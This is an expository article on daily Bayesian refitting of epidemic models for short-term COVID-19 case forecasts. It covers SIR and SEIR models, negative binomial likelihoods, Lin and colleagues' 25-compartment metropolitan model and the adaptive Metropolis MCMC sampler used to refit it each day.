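# Daily Bayesian refitting of epidemic models for short-term forecasts

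## Daily case reports, epidemic models and Bayesian forecasts

Short-term epidemic forecasts use the case reports up to today to predict how many cases health authorities will report on each day of the next two weeks. Hospitals use these forecasts to plan capacity, and governments use them to decide on restrictions. One common approach is to take a mathematical model of how the infection spreads, find the parameter values that agree with the reports so far, and run the model past today's date.

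Refitting means estimating a model's parameters again when a new case report arrives. Lin, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease with Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, did this every day in 2020 for the 15 most populous metropolitan areas of the United States, and forecast 14 days ahead. Their approach was Bayesian, so they estimated a probability distribution over parameter values, where other methods might give a single best value.

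### What a daily case count measures

A daily case count is the number of confirmed infections recorded that day. It can differ greatly from the number of people who caught the disease that day.

Delay accounts for part of the gap, because symptoms take days to appear, people wait before seeking a test, and results take time to come back and reach a database. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) estimated a median of 11.4 days between infection and report in Germany in spring 2020. Today's count therefore mostly reflects transmission a week and a half ago. Where an agency dates cases by infection or by the start of symptoms, the most recent days also look too low, because some of their reports have yet to come in.

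Many infections are never reported. Lin and colleagues estimated that surveillance caught about 12% of new cases in the New York City area. A low detection rate does little harm to estimates of how fast an epidemic is growing, provided the rate stays constant. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, point out that the rate changed during COVID-19 as test supplies, testing criteria and public interest in testing changed. Any of these changes can raise or lower the case count even when transmission is constant.

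Daily counts are also noisy. Laboratories report fewer cases at weekends and catch up during the week, and counts fluctuate even after allowing for this. Some agencies stop reporting daily during a long outbreak, but daily models may still be usable. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nouvellet (2026) reconstructed daily counts from weekly totals for 13 US states and got forecasts as good as those from the true daily counts.

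The goal is still to predict the daily case reports, including their flaws, so a forecasting model needs one part that describes infections and another that turns infections into reports.

### From transmission rate to growth

The usual starting point for the infection part is a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups and specifies how fast people move between them. The simplest one in common use is the SIR model, with groups for susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$) people in a population of size $N$:

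$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of contacts a person has per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infectious people who stop being infectious each day, so $1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period. The basic reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}_0 = \beta/\gamma$, is the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible.

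The equations assume that people mix at random, that nobody is born, dies or loses immunity, and that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ never change. Assuming a constant $\beta$ causes forecasters the most trouble, because people who hear about an epidemic tend to change whom they meet.

Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the equation for $I$ simplifies:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma) I, \qquad I(t) = I(0)\, e^{(\beta - \gamma)t}$$

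Infections then grow exponentially at the rate $r = \beta - \gamma$, and double every $\ln 2 / r$ days. For Germany between 2 and 15 March 2020, Dehning and colleagues estimated a transmission rate of 0.41 per day, a recovery rate of 0.12 and a growth rate of 0.28, which implies a doubling every two and a half days. (These are medians, so the growth rate need not exactly equal the difference between the other two.) By the end of the month, after three rounds of restrictions, their estimate of the transmission rate had fallen to 0.09, below the recovery rate, and new infections were shrinking by about 3% a day.

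Growth also slows without any change in behaviour, because the susceptible share $S/N$ falls. In the SIR model, the number of infectious people peaks when $S/N$ drops to $1/\mathcal{R}_0$.

Most infections do not make people infectious straight away. The SEIR model adds an exposed group ($E$) for people who are infected but cannot yet infect others:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta \frac{SI}{N} - \sigma E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \sigma E - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

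Here $1/\sigma$ is the average time spent in the exposed group. The extra stage slows the epidemic down. Heng and Althaus (2020), in *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves*, give the early growth rate in each model, with $D = 1/\gamma$ for the infectious period and $D' = 1/\sigma$ for the exposed one:

$$\text{SIR: } \mathcal{R}_0 = 1 + rD \qquad\qquad \text{SEIR: } \mathcal{R}_0 = (1 + rD')(1 + rD)$$

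If $\mathcal{R}_0 = 2$ and each stage lasts four days, cases double every 2.8 days in the SIR model and every 6.7 days in the SEIR model. Conversely, the same observed growth rate $r$ implies a higher $\mathcal{R}_0$ under SEIR. Two modellers can therefore disagree substantially about $\mathcal{R}_0$ and still make nearly the same forecast for next week, because that forecast depends mainly on $r$.

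### Bayes' rule for a model's parameters

Write $\theta$ for the unknown parameters and $y$ for the reports so far. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data came in. The likelihood, $p(y \mid \theta)$, is the probability of the observed reports $y$ if $\theta$ were the true value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, which is the distribution of the parameters after taking the data into account.

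Suppose yesterday's count was 100, and a forecaster considers only three possibilities for daily growth: 0%, 10% and 20%. The forecaster thinks 10% the likeliest. Today's count turns out to be 118. If counts scatter around their expected value according to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the calculation goes like this:

| Daily growth | Prior | Expected count today | Probability of exactly 118 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
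|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 100 | 0.0079 | 0.0020 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 110 | 0.0276 | 0.0138 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 120 | 0.0361 | 0.0090 | 0.36 |

The "no growth" option now has very little probability. The 20% option fits today's count best, but the 10% option is still the most probable because it started with twice the probability of the 20% option.

Real case counts are much noisier than Poisson counts, so forecasters often use a negative binomial distribution instead, which has an extra parameter for the additional scatter. With the value Lin and colleagues estimated for New York, an expected count of 110 has a standard deviation of about 33, compared with 10 under Poisson. With that much noise, the posterior in the table becomes 23%, 51% and 26%, hardly different from the prior. A single day's report provides very little information about growth, and it takes a run of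 reports favoring the same growth rate to shift the estimate. The assumed noise level therefore largely determines how fast a daily refit reacts to a change.

The posterior for a continuous parameter is a curve, usually summarized by a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the probability. In *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020) fitted the SIR model to 14 days of data from a 1978 influenza outbreak in a British boarding school with 763 pupils. Their loose prior for $\beta$ ruled out little except negative values and values much above 4. The 95% credible interval was 1.63 to 1.84 for $\beta$ and 2.7 to 3.9 for $\mathcal{R}_0$.

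Data do not always constrain the parameters so well. In the early German data, Dehning and colleagues found that many pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with the same difference fitted equally well. The posterior for the recovery rate $\gamma$ was almost the same as the prior. Someone reading only the final estimate could easily think it came from the data.

### From parameters to a forecast

A forecast has to account for both uncertainty about the parameters and noise in future reports, which the predictive distribution combines. To build this distribution, the forecaster draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, runs the model forward, adds random reporting noise to each day's expected count, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the simulated counts for a given day is the 95% credible interval for that day's report.

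How much each kind of uncertainty matters depends on how far ahead we forecast. In the three-candidate example, the expected counts for tomorrow, starting from today's 118, are 118, 130 and 142. That spread is smaller than the day-to-day noise in New York's reports. Two weeks ahead, the expected counts are 118, 448 and 1,515, and uncertainty about growth far outweighs the other kinds.

Working through a table of parameter values is impractical once a model has several parameters. Lin and colleagues' basic model had seven adjustable ones, and trying 100 values of each would take $10^{14}$ runs of the model. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this with a random walk. The algorithm starts from one set of parameter values and proposes another, typically nearby. It runs the model with the proposed values over the whole history of reports and computes prior times likelihood. If the result is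 higher than at the current position, the walk moves there. If it is lower, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stays where it is. The unknown scaling constant in Bayes' rule cancels out of that ratio, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Over many steps the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the positions visited are a sample from the posterior once the early ones, which still reflect the starting point, are discarded. Dehning and colleagues used a more refined variant and ran four such walks, called chains, for 4,000 steps each after 1,000 steps of warm-up. Daily refitting takes a lot of computation because every proposal requires running the model over all the data.

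In principle, if the parameters are constant, using yesterday's posterior as today's prior and multiplying in the likelihood of the new data gives exactly the same answer as analysing the whole series again. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006), in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, published a Bayesian method for estimating the reproduction number during an epidemic and tested it on the 1,755 cases of the 2003 Hong Kong outbreak. Bettencourt and Ribeiro (2008), in *Real Time Bayesian Estimation of the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used each week's posterior as the next week's prior to track H5N1 avian influenza in Vietnam and Indonesia. Their method relied on an SIR-type growth formula, and Gostic and colleagues showed that it underestimates high reproduction numbers when the disease has an exposed stage.

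Yesterday's posterior is also hard to use as today's prior when it exists only as a list of MCMC samples. Sequential Monte Carlo methods address this by reweighting the samples as new reports arrive.

### Three ways to use a new report

The forecast origin is the date of the last data used in a forecast, and the horizon is the number of days from the origin to the predicted date. When Lin and colleagues used reports up to 21 June 2020 to predict the count for 5 July, the origin was 21 June and the horizon was 14 days.

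The state of an epidemic model is the number of people currently in each compartment, and a parameter, such as $\beta$ or $\gamma$, governs how the state changes. Whether a quantity is treated as state or parameter is partly the modeller's choice. For example, Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, let the transmission rate drift at random from day to day and so count it as part of the state.

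Suppose a forecaster fitted a model ten days ago, when reports had reached 100 a day, and estimated growth of 5% a day. Reports have since grown by 10% a day and now stand at 259. There are three ways to forecast the number of daily reports one week from today.

A fit-once forecast takes the least computation. It estimates the parameters on one date and runs the model forward with no further data. It gives 229 for next week, which is already below today's count.

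The forecaster could instead keep the parameters but update the state. The model then starts from 259, still growing at 5%, and the forecast is 365. This corrects the starting level but not the growth rate, so the error grows again as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Refitting re-estimates every parameter. If the last ten days of reports are enough to reveal the 10% growth, the forecast becomes 505, which the series will reach if nothing else changes. But a refit on all the data also has to fit the older, slower period, so a model with a single constant growth rate will estimate a rate between the old and new ones. Some forecasters therefore refit only on a recent window. This makes the forecast react faster to changes but leaves fewer reports to average out the noise.

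If growth had stayed at 5%, the three forecasts would have differed only by noise, and the extra computing would have improved them very little. The choice matters most when transmission is changing, which is also when forecasting is hard for any method. Johansson (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that case forecasts one to four weeks ahead generally did worst when reports were changing rapidly.

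Forecasters in other fields draw the same distinction under other names. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) follows an older convention in which "updating" a model means feeding new data to the existing fit and "recalibrating" it means estimating it again. Forecasters usually refit classical statistical models at every step, but they often give machine-learning models new inputs and retrain them only occasionally, because those models take more computation to train.

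Lin and colleagues' model is deterministic, so the parameters and the start date of the epidemic determine the number of people in every compartment on every later day. Their estimate of today's state can only change if the parameters change too, so each daily refit revises both together.

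## The model and likelihood behind one daily forecasting system

Each day in 2020, Lin and colleagues took the latest county case counts from The New York Times's public repository and added them to get totals for 15 metropolitan areas. They then fitted the same model separately to each area, using every daily count since 21 January 2020, the date of the first reported US case.

The system models metropolitan areas rather than states because the federal government draws metropolitan boundaries around social and economic ties, so one epidemic curve is more likely to describe the whole population. New York's data support this. When each county's curve was scaled by its total, the curves varied about eight times less among the 23 counties of the New York City area than among the 62 counties of New York state.

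### Twenty-five groups of people

The model extends SEIR by grouping people according to behaviour as well as stage of infection. Mixing people live as usual, protected people practise social distancing, and quarantined people infect nobody.

| Stage | Mixing | Protected | Quarantined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | $S_M$ | $S_P$ | none |
| Incubating, stage 1 | $E_{1,M}$ | $E_{1,P}$ | none |
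| Incubating, stages 2 to 5 | $E_{2,M}$ to $E_{5,M}$ | $E_{2,P}$ to $E_{5,P}$ | $E_{2,Q}$ to $E_{5,Q}$ |
| Past incubation, never symptomatic | $A_M$ | $A_P$ | $A_Q$ |
| Mild symptoms | $I_M$ | $I_P$ | $I_Q$ |

Three more groups, for the severely ill ($H$), the recovered ($R$) and the dead ($D$), bring the total to 25. Each group has its own differential equation.

The model divides the incubation period into five stages. With a single exposed group, people would leave at a constant rate, so symptoms would, unrealistically, be most likely to appear immediately after infection. Passing through several stages in a row produces an Erlang distribution, which peaks some time after infection. A clinical study of 181 confirmed cases had found that six stages of 0.88 days fitted well. The model uses five stages of 1.06 days, for an average incubation period of 5.3 days, because they give almost the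 same shape and take less computing. Only people in the last four stages can infect others or test positive.

New infections per day among mixing and protected people are

$$\beta\,\frac{S_M}{S_0}\,(\phi_M + m_b\,\phi_P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_b\,\beta\,\frac{S_P}{S_0}\,(\phi_M + m_b\,\phi_P)$$

where $S_0$ is the area's population and $\phi_M$ and $\phi_P$ are the effective numbers of infectious people in each group. For the mixing group,

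$$\phi_M = I_M + \rho_E\,(E_{2,M}+E_{3,M}+E_{4,M}+E_{5,M}) + \rho_A A_M$$

The weights $\rho_E$ and $\rho_A$ give the infectiousness of people without symptoms relative to people with symptoms. The factor $m_b$, which the authors set at 0.1, reduces transmission for each person protected by distancing. Transmission therefore runs at a tenth of the normal rate between a mixing and a protected person, and at a hundredth between two protected people.

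Infected people also leave circulation when testing and contact tracing move them into quarantine, at a rate of 0.0038 per day. People with symptoms isolate themselves much faster, at 0.4 per day. Counting recovery, they stay in circulation for about two days on average.

### Distancing as a setpoint

On a date $\sigma$, people begin to move between the mixing and protected groups. For susceptible people, the flow into the protected group is

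$$\lambda_0\,[\,p_0 S_M - (1-p_0)\,S_P\,]$$

The infected groups exchange people in the same way. If the total $S = S_M + S_P$ barely changes, the expression simplifies to $\lambda_0(p_0 S - S_P)$. The protected group then grows towards a share $p_0$ of the population, quickly at first and more slowly as it gets close:

$$S_P(t) \approx p_0 S\,\big(1 - e^{-\lambda_0 (t-\sigma)}\big)$$

With the New York estimates, $p_0 = 0.87$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.10$ per day, the protected share is 44% after a week and 83% after 30 days. It then stays near 87% as long as the parameters do not change. The basic model allows only one such change in behaviour, but the authors could add a second distancing period, with three more parameters, where needed to fit the data.

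### Fourteen fixed values and seven estimated ones

Daily case counts carry too little information to estimate every parameter, so Lin and colleagues fixed 14 of them. Two of these set the area's population (19.2 million for New York) and the number of infected people with symptoms at the start (one). Three others describe severe illness and do not affect predicted case counts. The appendix to their 2021 article, *Daily Forecasting of Regional Epidemics*, explains where the other nine come from.

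| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of leaving each incubation stage, $k_L$ | 0.94 per day | Incubation times of 181 cases |
| Share who never develop symptoms, $f_A$ | 0.44 | 311 of 712 infected people on the cruise ship Diamond Princess |
| Rate of leaving the mild stage, $c_I$ | 0.12 per day | Virus cultures from nine patients |
| Recovery rate without symptoms, $c_A$ | 0.26 per day | Time to a negative test in 89 people, minus incubation |
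| Infectiousness before symptoms, $\rho_E$ | 1.1 | PCR tests of 41 people |
| Infectiousness without symptoms, $\rho_A$ | 0.9 | PCR tests of 30 people |
| Quarantine rate, $k_Q$ | 0.0038 per day | US tests per day and average household size |
| Self-isolation rate, $j_Q$ | 0.4 per day | Assumption |
| Effect of distancing, $m_b$ | 0.1 | Assumption |

Some of these values are very rough. The 1.1 for $\rho_E$ appears to be the ratio of two median cycle thresholds, 24.8 for people with symptoms and 23.1 for people about to develop them. A cycle threshold is the number of rounds of copying a PCR test needs to detect the virus. Each round roughly doubles the genetic material, so a gap of 1.7 rounds would mean that people about to develop symptoms carry about three times as much virus, rather than 10% more. The authors call both infectiousness estimates crude. The estimate of $\beta$ can shift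 to make up for most of such an error, which limits its effect on forecasts.

The other seven parameters are estimated afresh each day. These are the best-fitting values for New York from data up to 21 June 2020, with time measured in days from midnight at the start of 21 January:

| Parameter | Meaning | New York estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | Start of transmission | 33 days (23 February) |
| $\sigma$ | Start of distancing | 33 days (23 February) |
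| $p_0$ | Distancing setpoint | 0.87 |
| $\lambda_0$ | Speed of moving to the setpoint | 0.10 per day |
| $\beta$ | Transmission rate without distancing | 2.0 per day |
| $f_D$ | Share of new symptomatic cases reported | 0.12 |
| $r$ | Dispersion of daily reports | 12 |

The priors are uniform over wide ranges. That for $\beta$ runs from zero to a million per day, so it does nothing to rule out implausible values, and New York's 2.0 does look implausible. Mallela, Neumann and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Inference of State-Level COVID-19 Basic Reproduction Numbers across the United States*, reused the model for all 50 states and derived its basic reproduction number:

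$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \beta\left(\frac{1-f_A}{c_I} + \frac{f_A\,\rho_A}{c_A} + \frac{4\rho_E}{k_L}\right) \approx 10.9\,\beta$$

The terms in brackets are the average times a person spends in each infectious stage, weighted by infectiousness. A $\beta$ of 2.0 gives an $\mathcal{R}_0$ of about 22. The highest $\mathcal{R}_0$ that Mallela and colleagues found for any state was 7.1, for New Jersey, where $\beta$ was 0.65. Since about three quarters of New Jersey's population lives in the New York metropolitan area, a real threefold difference between the two is hard to believe.

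The likely explanation is the start of distancing, $\sigma$. In the New York fit, distancing begins on the same day as transmission, about three weeks before Americans widely adopted it. Mallela and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the first day on which a state's cumulative reports reached 200, rather than estimating it. A high $\beta$ with early distancing can produce much the same curve of reports as a lower $\beta$ with later distancing, so case counts may not distinguish the two well.

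Lin and colleagues called their parameters identifiable in practice because the posterior for each one had a single peak, although they had no mathematical proof. A single peak does not guarantee that an estimate is close to the true value. Inaccurate estimates may not matter for a forecast of the next few days if the parameters together give the right recent trend.

### From infections to expected reports

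The next step converts the model's infections into case reports. Lin and colleagues assumed that surveillance finds only people with symptoms, and that people already in quarantine add a negligible number. If day $i$ runs from $t_i$ to $t_{i+1}$, the expected number of reports that day is

$$I_i = f_D \int_{t_i}^{t_{i+1}} k_L\,(1-f_A)\,\big[E_{5,P}(t) + E_{5,M}(t)\big]\,dt$$

The integral is the number of people outside quarantine who leave the last incubation stage with symptoms during the day.

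For New York, 1,000 expected reports correspond to about 8,300 people developing symptoms that day. Another 6,500 or so finish incubation without developing symptoms. The 12% detection rate applies only to symptomatic cases, which implies that about 7% of all infections are detected.

The model assumes that cases are reported on the day symptoms begin. Real reports arrive later and less evenly, but the model has no term for this, so the fit can only account for the delay through other parameters. For example, changing $t_0$ shifts the whole curve in time.

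### Negative binomial noise

Actual reports scatter around the expected number $I_i$. The authors described the scatter with a negative binomial distribution, which has two parameters, $r$ and $p_i$. They chose $p_i$ so that the mean equals the model's prediction:

$$p_i = \frac{r}{r + I_i}$$

The probability of seeing exactly $y_i$ reports is then

$$P(y_i) = \binom{y_i + r - 1}{y_i}\,p_i^{\,r}\,(1-p_i)^{y_i}$$

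and the variance is $I_i + I_i^2/r$. With 1,000 expected reports and $r = 12$, the variance is 84,333 and the standard deviation about 290. About 95% of reports would fall between 515 and 1,645. Under a Poisson distribution the standard deviation would be only 32. For large counts the second term dominates, so the noise stays close to 29% of the expected count however large the epidemic gets.

The model treats each day's noise as independent, so the probability of the whole series is the product of the daily probabilities. Computers handle the sum of the logarithms better, because a product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small to store:

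$$\ln L(\theta) = \sum_{i=0}^{m}\left[\ln\binom{y_i + r - 1}{y_i} + r\ln p_i + y_i\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

*Daily Forecasting of New Cases for Regional Epidemics of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, the preprint that Lin, Neumann and colleagues posted in July 2020, has two misprints in its likelihood. The lower entry of the binomial coefficient is $y_i - 1$ instead of $y_i$, and the formula for the whole series multiplies the logarithms instead of adding them. The published appendix adds the logarithms but keeps the wrong coefficient. The code very probably used the right one, because the printed version would give zero probability to any day without reports. On all other days it would push the estimate of $r$ towards zero whatever the data, so a fit could not have settled on $r = 12$.

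Suppose 1,300 cases are reported on a day when one set of parameter values predicts 1,000 and another predicts 1,200. Under the negative binomial, the log-probabilities of that count are −7.30 and −6.90, so the second set is about 1.5 times as likely to produce it. Ten consecutive days with the same counts and predictions would favour the second set by a factor of about 59. Under Poisson noise, the factor would be about $10^{16}$ after a single day, so one high Monday count could overturn the whole fit.

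### The model that could only peak once

Until June 2020, Lin and colleagues also fitted a simpler model to each area every day. This one left out transmission altogether. It assumed that the number of new infections over time follows the shape of a gamma distribution, a curve that can rise quickly and fall slowly, and then delayed each infection by a random incubation period:

$$I_i = N\int_{t_i}^{t_{i+1}}\!\int_{t_0}^{\tau} f_{LN}(\tau - s)\,f_\Gamma(s - t_0)\,ds\,d\tau$$

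Here $f_\Gamma$ is the gamma curve of infections, $f_{LN}$ is a log-normal distribution of incubation times, and $N$ is the number of cases that surveillance will detect over the whole epidemic. The model had four adjustable parameters besides $r$: $N$, the start date, and the two that set the shape of the gamma curve. A model like this is useful for a new disease because it can be used without knowing how the disease spreads.

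The New York fit to 21 June gave an $N$ of 470,000 and an $r$ of 4.4. The compartmental model, fitted to the same reports, had an $r$ of 12. At 1,000 expected cases, the standard deviation is about 480 with an $r$ of 4.4 and 290 with an $r$ of 12. Since the reports were identical, the larger standard deviation must come from the curve fitting them less well. A low $r$ can therefore reflect a poor model as well as erratic reporting.

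The gamma curve also has only one peak. In Atlanta, daily counts varied widely and showed no clear downward trend, but the fitted curve still peaked in late April or early May and then declined. Daily refitting could not solve this, because no parameter values would make the curve rise a second time. The model was dropped once all 15 areas had gone through more than one wave. The compartmental model with a single setpoint also has trouble with second waves, but a second distancing period can be added to it.

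### What the simplifications cost

The compartmental model is deterministic, but chance matters a lot when few people are infected, and a single imported case may not start an outbreak. The authors therefore built a stochastic version and fitted it to New York and Miami data up to 29 August 2020. It reproduced both epidemics, but its intervals were too wide for the observed scatter, and the deterministic version was better calibrated. They kept the deterministic version but noted that a stochastic model might do better if infections became rare. The comparison checked the models against the same data used to fit them, so it is only weak evidence about forecast performance.

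The assumption of constant detection is harder to defend. The share of cases that testing finds, $f_D$, is a single average over the whole period, though testing capacity grew enormously between February and June. If detection rose from 12% to 18% over a month while infections held steady, reports would grow by about 1.4% a day, and the model could fit this growth only with more transmission. The quarantine rate $k_Q$ has the same problem, because it is set as if the US had run about 500,000 tests a day from the start of the epidemic.

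The estimate of $f_D$ also strongly affects the implied number of people infected. Dividing the simpler model's total of 470,000 reported cases by 0.12, and then by the 56% of infections that cause symptoms, gives about seven million infections in an area of 19 million people. Surveys of antibodies in blood could test such a figure, and the authors suggested them as a way to improve the model.

The likelihood treats each day's noise as independent, which makes the credible intervals for the parameters too narrow. Weekend dips and reporting backlogs push several days' counts in the same direction, so each day adds less evidence than the likelihood assumes. If the ten days in the earlier example carried only as much information as three independent ones, the evidence for the second set of parameter values would shrink from a factor of 59 to about 3.4.

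Like SIR, the model assumes that people mix evenly within each group, and it has no age groups. Mallela and colleagues acknowledged that a more realistic model would give more refined estimates, but that adding realism would at some point make the model too complex to fit.

The estimate of the distancing setpoint $p_0$ depends on fixing $m_b$ at 0.1. When Lin and colleagues estimated $m_b$ from the data instead, the estimates of $m_b$ and $p_0$ rose and fell together, because distancing cuts the average susceptible person's exposure to a fraction $1 - (1-m_b)\,p_0$ of its normal level. That fraction is 0.22 with New York's values, and it would be the same if $m_b$ were 0.2 and 98% of people were distancing, or if $m_b$ were zero and 78% were. With data up to 26 June, the 95% credible interval for $p_0$ in New York was 0.85 to 0.90, which excludes both alternatives only because the calculation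 takes $m_b = 0.1$ as certain. Lin and colleagues therefore treated the protected group as an effective size, and their estimate does not show that 87% of New Yorkers were keeping their distance.

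## How the posterior is resampled each day with MCMC

Each day's case counts gave Lin and colleagues one more number for each metropolitan area. The run for an area then went through four steps:

1. Add the new report to the series, which adds one term to the log-likelihood.
2. Run MCMC to draw a fresh sample from the posterior, given the whole series.
3. Take parameter sets from that sample, run the model 14 days past today with each one, and add reporting noise.
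4. Read the median and the credible intervals off the simulated counts.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computing time because each step of the random walk solves the model again from the start of the epidemic. For New York on 21 June, that meant solving it over about 120 days.

### The Metropolis rule

The random walk's accept-or-reject step is called the Metropolis rule. It accepts a move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with probability

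$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\theta')\,p(y \mid \theta')}{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}\right)$$

The rule in this form needs a symmetric proposal, meaning that a step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is as likely as the reverse step. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the current position satisfies this. Lin and colleagues use uniform priors, which cancel within the allowed range, so only the likelihoods matter there. The sampler always rejects proposals outside that range, such as a distancing setpoint above 1, because their prior probability is zero.

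For example, at the New York noise level, $r = 12$, the current parameter values predict 1,000 reports on each of the last few days, and the proposed values predict 1,200. Both fit all earlier days equally well.

| Day | Actual report | Likelihood ratio for that day (proposed ÷ current) | Ratio for all days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 950 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
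| 4 | 1,300 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

In the run on day 3, the walk accepts this proposal with probability 0.43. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the walk moves if the number is below 0.43. Otherwise the walk stays where it is, and its current position enters the sample again. These repeats give more probable values more weight in the sample.

On day 4 a high report comes in and the ratio rises to 0.64. The day-4 walk therefore spends more time at the higher values than the day-3 walk did. Because one high report does not outweigh three low ones, the walk still spends more time at the lower values than at the higher ones.

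### Learning how far to step

The acceptance rule eventually samples from the correct posterior for almost any symmetric proposal, but a bad proposal can make this take a very long time. If the steps are tiny, the walk accepts nearly all of them but explores the posterior slowly. Huge steps mostly land on parameter values with almost no probability, so the walk rejects them and rarely moves.

Correlated parameters make this worse. If two parameters each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, their joint posterior is a thin diagonal ellipse about six times as long as it is wide. A random walk with equal-sized steps in every direction has to keep them short enough for the narrow side. The distance it covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so crossing the ellipse lengthwise takes about 40 times as many steps as crossing it sideways. New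 York's $\beta$ and $\sigma$ probably behave like this, because a change in one can offset a change in the other.

The solution is to propose steps with the same shape as the posterior. That shape is unknown at the start, but the chain itself provides an estimate of it. Lin and colleagues found it hard to choose one proposal that suited every area and date, so they used an adaptive method, Algorithm 4 in *A tutorial on adaptive MCMC* by Andrieu and Thoms (2008). It draws each proposal from a Gaussian distribution:

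$$\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta_i,\ \lambda_i \Sigma_i)$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each parameter varies and how each pair varies together, and $\lambda_i$ sets the overall step size. After accepting or rejecting, the algorithm updates a running mean $\mu$, the covariance and the step size:

$$\mu_{i+1} = \mu_i + \gamma_i(\theta_{i+1} - \mu_i)$$

$$\Sigma_{i+1} = \Sigma_i + \gamma_i\left[(\theta_{i+1}-\mu_i)(\theta_{i+1}-\mu_i)^{T} - \Sigma_i\right]$$

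$$\ln \lambda_{i+1} = \ln \lambda_i + \gamma_i(\alpha_i - \alpha^*)$$

The last line compares the acceptance probability $\alpha_i$ with a target $\alpha^*$. If the walk accepts too many proposals, its steps are too short, so $\lambda$ increases. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) gives 0.234 as the theoretically best target, so a well-tuned random walk rejects about three out of four proposals. For a Gaussian posterior with seven parameters, the theoretically best $\lambda$ is $2.38^2/7$, or about 0.81.

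The weight $\gamma_i$ is usually $1/i$, so later updates have less effect on $\lambda$. An acceptance probability of 0.60 raises $\lambda$ by about 0.4% at the 100th update and by 0.004% at the 10,000th. Lin and colleagues found that the step size settled after about 1,000 iterations.

The shrinking weights also make the adaptation fade away, which is the standard protection against sampling from the wrong distribution. Ordinary MCMC theory assumes that the next step depends only on the current position, but an adaptive sampler also uses the chain's whole history. If a sampler kept switching to shorter steps in one region, it would leave that region too rarely and overcount it. Andrieu and Thoms use toy examples to show that adaptive samplers can fail when they break certain basic conditions.

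Adapting the covariance and the step size at the same time can also make the steps overshoot, because the two are multiplied together and may both grow at once. *A Few Different Adaptive Metropolis Schemes* (2024) explains that the statistics package NIMBLE avoids this by averaging the old and new covariance estimates at the old step size before correcting the step size. Lin and colleagues started updating the step size only after 50,000 iterations of learning the covariance.

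### Six million model solutions a day

The first fit for each area had no earlier chain to use, so its initial proposals changed each parameter independently, with a standard deviation of 5% of the parameter's value. Later fits started from the previous day's best estimate, covariance matrix and step size.

| Phase | First run | Later days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Metropolis, to find a good fit | 50,000 iterations | 25,000 |
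| Learn the covariance | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Learn the step size | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Keep samples | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 400,000 |

Only the samples from the last phase count towards the posterior.

Each iteration solves the model once, except for the few whose proposals fall outside the allowed range. With 400,000 iterations for each of 15 areas, that is about 6 million solutions a day, and each solution integrates 25 differential equations over the whole epidemic. If one solution took a hundredth of a second, the job would take almost 17 hours on a single processor and a little over an hour with one processor per area. Lin and colleagues ran it on computer clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory and Northern Arizona University.

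Using more processors for one area helps less, because each step of a chain starts from the result of the one before. *PyBioNetFit and the Biological Property Specification Language* (2019) introduced a program for fitting biological models that uses a common workaround: it runs several independent chains and pools their samples. But each chain needs its own preparatory iterations, 100,000 in the case of Lin and colleagues. If they had split their 300,000 kept samples among four chains, each chain would have needed 175,000 iterations. The forecast would have been ready in less than half the time, but the number of model solutions per area would have risen from 400,000 to 700,000.

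### Why yesterday's posterior did not become today's prior

The Metropolis rule can't directly use yesterday's posterior as today's prior, although doing so seems to require much less computation because only one new report enters the calculation. The rule would need the value of yesterday's posterior at every $\theta$ the walk proposes, but yesterday's run produced 300,000 points and no formula, and a new proposal will almost never coincide with one of those points.

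Lin and colleagues decided against fitting a formula to the points because the posterior in some areas was far from Gaussian, and they expected any approximation to be inaccurate. The easiest choice would have been a Gaussian, which for seven parameters takes seven means and 28 variances and covariances.

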